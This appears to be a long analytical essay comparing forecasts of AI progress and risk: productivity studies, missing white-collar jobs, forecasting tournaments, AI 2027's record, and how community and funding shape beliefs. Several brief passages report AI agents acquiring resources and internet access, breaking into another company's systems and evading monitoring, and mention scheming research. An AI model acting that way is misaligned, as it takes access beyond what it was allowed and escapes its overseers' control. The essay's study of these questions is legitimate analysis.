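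The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This gives some support to the view that AI can clear its own bottlenecks, but the measure is crude, because code can be hard to maintain for years without anybody undoing it. The gain was small and statistically uncertain in code from before 2022, and most large organisations have a lot of old code. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, so their result is better read as an upper bound than as an average.

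Other studies fit the pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but finished software did not increase as much and employment did not change correspondingly. With AI agents, code review was again the bottleneck, as reviewers took longer and sent more work back. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in American code but had raised developers' output by only 3.6%.

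None of these studies measures profit, and the data that Demirer and colleagues used omit large firms' business software and programs that companies write for themselves. But if so much of the gain disappears in the industry that suits AI best, hospitals and insurers are unlikely to be doing much better.

### The missing office jobs

The strongest claim that AI has already changed the economy concerns hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026) gives the total as about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued along its 2005–19 path. The two groups attributed the shortfall to weak hiring rather than layoffs.

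White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI can hardly have started this decline, because fewer than 4% of firms were using it to produce anything in September 2023. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline to late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and mentions companies correcting their pandemic over-hiring. The November report adds higher interest rates as a possible cause. Either could have started the decline, and AI could have prolonged it.

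Comparing different groups of workers gives better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined payroll records up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The researchers controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, so a general rise in interest rates can't easily explain the result. The result also held when they excluded technology companies, which had done much of the over-hiring. The losses were mostly in jobs where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it.

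Similarly, the Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks this strengthens the case that AI is to blame, but that the technology industry's hiring correction is another likely cause.

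McKinsey Quarterly reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work rather than AI, because remote work makes beginners harder to train. It also reports that Yale's Budget Lab has found no clear effect of AI across the whole economy.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected their total employment in the past six months. Tabarrok notes that the rest were almost evenly split, with 2.3% reporting an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These figures may understate AI's effect on jobs. A manager who decides not to replace a departing junior analyst may not think of AI as the reason, and a few large employers can affect more jobs than thousands of small ones. The people Anthropic interviewed also described few layoffs but less hiring.

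On this evidence, AI has probably made it harder for young people to get started in some occupations. It is much less likely to account for most of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

### How each side reads the same figures

Gradualists think their prediction is coming true. AI's abilities have improved very quickly and people have been quick to try it, but output per hour is growing at an ordinary rate. Even a company with unlimited AI budgets and an order from its leadership took ten months to double its pull requests, and by then human attention was scarce. The survey results fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deploying a technology and reorganising around it.

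Writers with short timelines answer that they expected slow adoption at this stage. In *AI 2027*, automated research comes first, so slow change in ordinary offices is no reason to think the research is going slowly. They are right about this, and slow adoption therefore supports the gradualists' case less than gradualists think. If both sides expected productivity growth of about 2% in 2026, then growth of 2.1% is not evidence for either view.

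By the same reasoning, the rationalists can't claim much support from economic data. Yudkowsky's version is the hardest to test because he expects no warning in the growth figures, whereas Christiano's slow takeoff would be obvious in them.

Some results would count against the gradualist view. American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year in the best decade of the computer era. If it grew by more than 5% in both 2028 and 2029, without a recession beforehand to inflate the growth rate, it would be hard to argue that AI was following the usual pattern. The same would be true if white-collar employment fell by a fifth by 2030 while output in white-collar industries kept rising. A repeat of the GitHub study might provide evidence sooner. If AI were raising releases nearly as much as commits by 2028, the human bottlenecks in software would have mostly gone, and gradualists would need a good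 reason to expect those in other office work to last for decades.

The most awkward outcome for the short-timeline side would be a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 followed by productivity growth of 2% in 2030. The AI Futures Project would have correctly forecast progress inside AI labs but overestimated its effect on the economy. Revenue, one of the group's own forecasting anchors, could disappoint sooner. If Anthropic is taking in less than $34 billion a quarter (twice its figure for the third quarter of 2026) by the end of 2027, its models can't be getting more useful to customers as fast as the forecasts imply. The forecasters would have one plausible excuse, that the company was keeping its best models and most of its chips for its own research. That excuse would be more convincing if they said now what share of its chips Anthropic would have to hold back.

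## How each side forecasts, and how well it has done

Both sides have been making predictions long enough for others to check some of them, but they forecast in different ways and so have often predicted different things. Rationalists tend to build a causal model of how AI improves, put a number on each part and follow the trends forward, as the AI Futures Project does. Their critics more often start with what happened in similar cases, such as earlier technologies or earlier warnings of catastrophe, and depart from that only with strong evidence.

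The division isn't absolute. Alexander's use of Lindy's Law relies on how long other trends have lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a causal framework, in which a long chain of steps separates a new ability from its effects on society. They use history mainly to judge how long those steps take.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Anyone who starts from similar cases has to decide which cases are similar. Statisticians call the chosen group a reference class. An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace turns it into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, then

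chance of it next time = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Suppose a sceptic counts 1,000 important inventions, none of which wiped out humanity. The rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ 1,002, or about 0.1%. A more worried person counts the large mammal species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent. If 6 out of 10 died out, the rule gives 7 ÷ 12, or about 58%. Both counts are invented, but they show that two people could accept all of each other's facts and still start from estimates that differ by a factor of almost 600.

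Neither class fits AI well. Earlier inventions couldn't make plans, and mammoths didn't design humans the way people design AI. Failed predictions of extinction are an even worse guide, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one, so the record would look the same whether past risks had been large or small. Warnings about lesser disasters are more useful, since people would have survived to count the ones that came true.

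The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, described below, one reader argued that sceptics can simply point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs several steps of logic to explain why it will happen. Another replied that this may explain why the worried side's arguments are long but doesn't make them more reliable, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The worried forecasters in the study thought instead that survival depends on a long chain of assumptions. Their summary began by saying that "non-extinction requires many things to go right".

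How far the same evidence should move people depends on where they start. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. The worried person's go from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence that is 333 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

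### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether discussion can close gaps like this. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, it had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting short-term events. Its four stages rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

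The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
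| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but the superforecasters much more. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

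Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. Assuming that the world changes slowly usually works well, but it led the superforecasters to underestimate progress in AI.

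### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and people in effective altruism had recommended them. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

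At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts said the arguments weren't the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

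The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without any. In the summer of 2026, METR found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated to acquire resources and internet access. This may not meet the exact terms of the question, but by their own account the sceptics should now be a little more worried.

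Neither AI's near-term economic effects nor its progress in many other abilities was a strong crux. Much of the evidence the two sides argue over, including most test scores and productivity figures, would therefore hardly change these people's views on extinction.

The sceptics and the worried group were closer on some other questions than in their headline forecasts. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. For a broad set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and very low well-being, their medians were 30% and 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that very capable machines would arrive this century and that people would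 stay in charge for centuries afterwards, whereas *AI 2027* allows for a gap of months between the arrival of such machines and people losing control.

### What larger groups expect

Since 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. The table compares some of the panel's dates with those from other groups.

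| Who | When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | End of 2025 | Strong AGI | November 2033 |
| Panel's experts | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

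*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey of 2,778 people behind the first two rows. The 2116 date appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). As the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, some researchers were asked about tasks and others about full automation, meaning when machines will be able to do every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for full automation therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The researchers seem to have pictured something different when they read the word "occupation", and neither date deserves much trust.

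The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that they will. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date by which AGI is 50% likely to around 2057. The panel also used a demanding definition, under which the AI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Metaculus date is much earlier, though its question also includes a test of robotics, which many other definitions leave out.

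Unusual wording also led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport a result of its own. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later say that each had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw* (2025), objected to the Institute's interpretation, titotal explained the error in detail, and the Institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

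The panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026 its experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. METR measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Within a year, AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

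The panel's forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. An expert who expected slow progress but saw rapid progress should raise their estimate of this risk about fivefold. The same experts expect rapid progress to bring large benefits, such as a ten-year increase in life expectancy, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

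AI researchers have a mixed record of forecasting progress in their own field. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Later groups expected slower progress than occurred. In 2022, researchers expected AI to need until about 2027 to write simple Python code, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic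 risk*).

### How *AI 2027* has done

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They worked out the pace of progress on each measurable prediction, and found that overall it was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
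| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The forecasters were far off on the coding score. The record was 72% when the story came out, and they expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and they think that by early 2026 nobody had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5. They underestimated revenue, which by September 2026 was far above the story's forecast, on Todd's figures. Their description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable, and useful mainly for coding, was about right.

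They were grading themselves, so their judgment calls matter. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% or a median of 84% in February. They reported a lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. They were more lenient with themselves on time horizons. Progress matched what their model should have shown, but it was only 66% as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. I think 66% is the fairer grade because readers in April 2025 saw the graph.

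At a constant 70% pace, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from about October 2027 to early 2029, and at 90% it would run from March 2027 to the spring of 2028. But a good grade for 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence for the takeoff, because the story required only ordinary progress in those years. Test scores are also an uncertain guide to timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AGI) before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later. But Epoch points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline if they don't think the tests measure progress towards AGI.

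### The records of individual forecasters

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on a 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten, whose author later worked with him on *AI 2027*, says he got nearly all of it right. His misses included expecting American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, both of which happened in 2022. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that never arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say the ones about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. His record supports their view that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects.

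For 2025, Cotra predicted higher scores than AI achieved on nearly every benchmark, and far too little revenue. She records on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she predicted about $17 billion for the leading companies and that the actual figure was $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she predicted revenue of $110 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had probably passed that by the end of November. A causal model can fail even when most of its parts are sound, as the one in her biological anchors report did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was close on spending and on the price of computing, but methods improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed, which was enough to make the forecast wrong.

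Todd, who has argued for short timelines, compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts less so. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of this happening that year at 5%. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects keep failing on it.

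People have also predicted faster progress than occurred. Good's ultraintelligent machine hadn't arrived by 2000, and AI has spent years in the range between village idiot and Einstein that Yudkowsky expected it to cross almost at once. Vinge could still be right, since his range runs to 2030. More recently, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by then. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's prediction as mostly false and Taelin's as false. "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has done better. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that freely downloadable models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

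Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to grade because they have made few dated predictions. They say their thesis is about how technology affects society, not about any particular effect, and describe it as "a very weak claim". Their prediction that AI wouldn't clearly outdo trained teams of human forecasters can be tested, though. Alexander reports that specialised AIs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but were recently worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The prediction could still prove right if AI forecasting stays at about this level, but that seems unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor have done better on the economy. They expected slow change there, but so did most other forecasters, including Todd.

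Pinker's record is in dispute. Alexander says Pinker thought in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI was unlikely to get much more intelligent than it already was. The 2022 argument was partly about simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and the task lengths that METR measures have grown exponentially since, so he was wrong by that measure. But doubting exponential growth is a weaker claim than expecting no further progress, and Alexander's summary is harsher than this quotation justifies.

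Pinker has been unfair in return. His November essay quotes the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills everyone, then says that the forecasters' most likely year is about six weeks away. But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of superhuman AI, and the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. Pinker does mention that their medians were later than 2027.

### Extinction leaves no one to score it

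In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

This isn't surprising, because Kokotajlo's good record is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, not about whether it would kill everyone. Someone could predict every benchmark score until 2030 and still not know whether engineers can control a superintelligence, since no benchmark measures that. A reader of the Lifland and Kokotajlo grading made a similar point about the scenario itself, that revenue and test scores are easy to grade, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

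Waiting won't do much to show which forecast is better either. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, and another gives 0.12%. The first expects a risk of about 0.3% a year, and so a 97% chance of surviving the next ten years. Surviving them would shift the odds towards the second person by a factor of only 1.03, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasts that concentrate the risk in a short period are easier to test. Three years without extinction would shift the odds by a factor of two against someone who had given a 50% chance of extinction within them.

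Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. But any number of these events would be consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which concerns the first AI strong enough to defeat humanity. The most useful predictions would be about control. Both sides could predict now how often companies will catch their own agents evading monitoring in 2027, and how long each case will go unnoticed. Fewer detected cases would be good news only if outsiders were also checking for ones the companies had missed.

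## Explaining the other side by its community and its interests

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so people often judge it by who made it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

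Journalists then looked into where such people came from. Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist scene, according to Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*. The article calls popular versions of the rationalists' ideas absurd and says it is worrying that so many of the people predicting extinction belong to that community. But it adds that this wouldn't show AI is fine.

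### When does it matter where a belief came from?

All beliefs, including true ones, have causes. A belief's causes count against it only if they would have produced it whether or not it was true. Someone who says it's raining after looking out of the window would have said something else on a dry day, but someone who says it every morning out of habit gives you no evidence about the weather, even if they happen to be right.

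Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and then an expert warns you that it is. How far you should move depends on how likely she was to warn you in either case:

| Chance she warns you if AI is very dangerous | Chance she warns you if it isn't | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row, her warning gives you no reason to move from 10% in either direction. Any argument she offers is unaffected, because you can check it yourself. Explanations by community or interests therefore matter most when outsiders have to take somebody's word. For example, hardly anyone can examine the evidence behind METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's extra speed, whereas anyone can examine the argument for instrumental convergence.

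### How many independent opinions are there?

The most serious explanation of the high-risk view is that its holders have copied one another. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from this study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk all thinking alike.

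Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong instead of in journals, partly because journals are too slow for people who expect superintelligence within years. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences. One common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The article adds that many safety researchers have close friends or partners at the AI companies.

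Economists call one way that copying can mislead people an information cascade. Imagine that people decide in turn whether AI is dangerous. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not why. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because two opinions outweigh one. So should the fourth, and the hundredth. All of them agree, but only two people's evidence has counted. The first two are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so a crowd that follows them is wrong

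0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

of the time. If all hundred had voted on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Reasonable people can count the same evidence twice, and those who treat one another's probabilities as evidence are especially likely to do so. In the coin example from the Sequences, you start at odds of 4 to 1 for heads, and a trusted friend's report moves you to 3 to 1 for tails. If a second friend reports equally strong evidence and you count it as new, you reach 36 to 1 for tails. But if she got her evidence from the first friend, you should have stayed at 3 to 1.

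The AI Futures Project's November forecasts were all reactions to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report. METR isn't entirely separate from the community either. As Transformer points out, it has hired people from 80,000 Hours and from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

But copying within the community can't explain all of the worry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence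 or only heard of it, so most of them can't have become concerned by studying the community's main argument. But the concern was mild, and 43% also said that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks.

People in the community also disagree openly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than its author had expected. *aog's Shortform* describes two influential groups. One, around MIRI and LessWrong, wants to pause or stop AI development, while the other, which includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, works with the AI companies on practical safety techniques. LessWrong also hosted a discussion of Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which attacks the community. One reader disagreed with much of the piece but was glad to have it. The AI Futures Project paid titotal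 for finding faults in its model.

But people who disagree fiercely can still share an assumption that none of them has tested. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made this complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks the field takes for granted that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, although no AI has evolved by struggling to survive. If he is right, someone with a p(doom) of 5% and someone with 95% may both rely on the same mistake. Instrumental convergence doesn't require animal instincts, but it does require an AI that pursues goals over time, and Drexler doubts that every capable system must do so.

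A close community may also misread what it sees. In the 1970s, some scientists who were trying to teach apes language read too much into the animals' behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares their work to research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. It finds that many claims of scheming rest on anecdotes, and that most of the papers come from a small set of overlapping authors who already expected AGI soon. It doesn't argue that scheming is impossible. This criticism applies less to the incidents of summer 2026, because it was clear without any theory of AI motives that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI had every reason to play it down.

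### The comparison with religion

According to Duncan, the rationalists' winter gathering in December 2025 had a choir of 28, readings, and chandeliers that dimmed one by one as the programme moved towards an uncertain future. Its organiser, Raymond Arnold, started the event in a New York apartment in 2011 and has called himself a sort of "village priest". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of AI safety as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion.

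The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru place the community in a longer tradition. In 2023 they coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, as Dhruv Mathur explains in the student newspaper Felix. Longtermists think protecting the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now.

None of this is much evidence for or against the belief. People who correctly expected a disaster would also want company, songs and a place to share their fear. How believers respond when a prophecy fails is more revealing. The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities, grades its own predictions and has moved its dates both earlier and later, which sects don't usually do.

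The comparison fits Yudkowsky and Soares better. They count misbehaviour by AI as support for their argument, but say they would also expect the good behaviour seen so far. Under the rules of probability that Yudkowsky taught his readers, if bad behaviour makes their theory more likely, good behaviour must make it at least slightly less likely.

### Shared funders

Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The figure comes from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Money like this can affect what researchers say even when everyone is honest. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics Part 1* points out that funders can unintentionally skew published opinion by rewarding work that appeals to them.

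If 1,000 young researchers have p(doom) estimates spread evenly between 0% and 50%, their average is 25%. If a foundation funds only those above 40%, the field will have 200 researchers who average 45%, although none has changed their mind. This would happen whether or not AI was dangerous, so agreement among people who work in AI safety is poor evidence of danger. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott describe a related problem in their study of effective altruism, whose members rely on claims to technical expertise to justify their work and also try to change what counts as expertise. A community that influences who counts as an expert will tend to find support for its views in surveys of experts.

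The field now depends less on one foundation. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The new money is only partly independent, because policymakers in America and Europe have turned to the same community for solutions, as Ahmed and colleagues note. The community's critics also need funders. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and invited readers to help pay for it.

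Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of Duncan's essay, says that the people who assess AI and the people they assess belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. It calls for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside supervision. People who fear superintelligence have at least as much reason to want these safeguards as people who don't.

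### Do AI companies gain by frightening people?

Some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound all-powerful. Others say it distracts people from present harms, or that it encourages governments to ban everyone except a few large firms. Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began warning about it that year too. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry.

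Some people have also risked or given up money for their views. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, though it could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon left two months before his shares vested, according to Duncan. He denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and the timing of his departure makes a stunt seem unlikely. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the warning by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, the Associated Press reported.

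This is enough to reject the idea that the fear is just a sales pitch. It doesn't show that the fear is justified, because people have given up far more than shares for false beliefs. Coxon worked on pretraining and had seen how fast the models were improving, so his testimony is some evidence of their progress. But he has the same arguments as anybody else about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, and he probably met them in the rationalist community.

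Alexander's reply doesn't rule out a subtler version of the commercial explanation. Amodei's fear of AI predates his company, but an AI company could not exist without the further belief that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do. Transformer calls the public use of this argument "safety-washing". Anthropic's leaders would have a strong motive to believe the argument even if it were wrong, so outsiders should give little weight to their opinion of it and look at their reasons.

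Commercial pressure can also push the other way. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides.

### Why gradualists might expect normality

The usual explanation of the gradualist view is normality bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on much as before and to play down warnings of disaster. In the arguments collected in *Why They Disagree* (2025), six speakers say that complacency and denial are delaying work on AI safety.

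Predicting no change is usually sensible, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed. But someone who always predicts no change would do so whether or not AI was an exception, so their prediction is no evidence either way.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for normality rather than just assuming it. They give reasons anyone can check for the delays they expect, and they have said what would prove them wrong. Their newsletter is named after their thesis, so they have something to lose by changing their minds, but they now study recursive self-improvement in case they are wrong.

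Professional distaste better explains why many other academics ignored the subject. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most of them wrote off the community as "very fringe". A young scientist who talked about superintelligence in 2015 risked looking like a crank, so most scientists' silence at the time is weak evidence of whether the idea was good.

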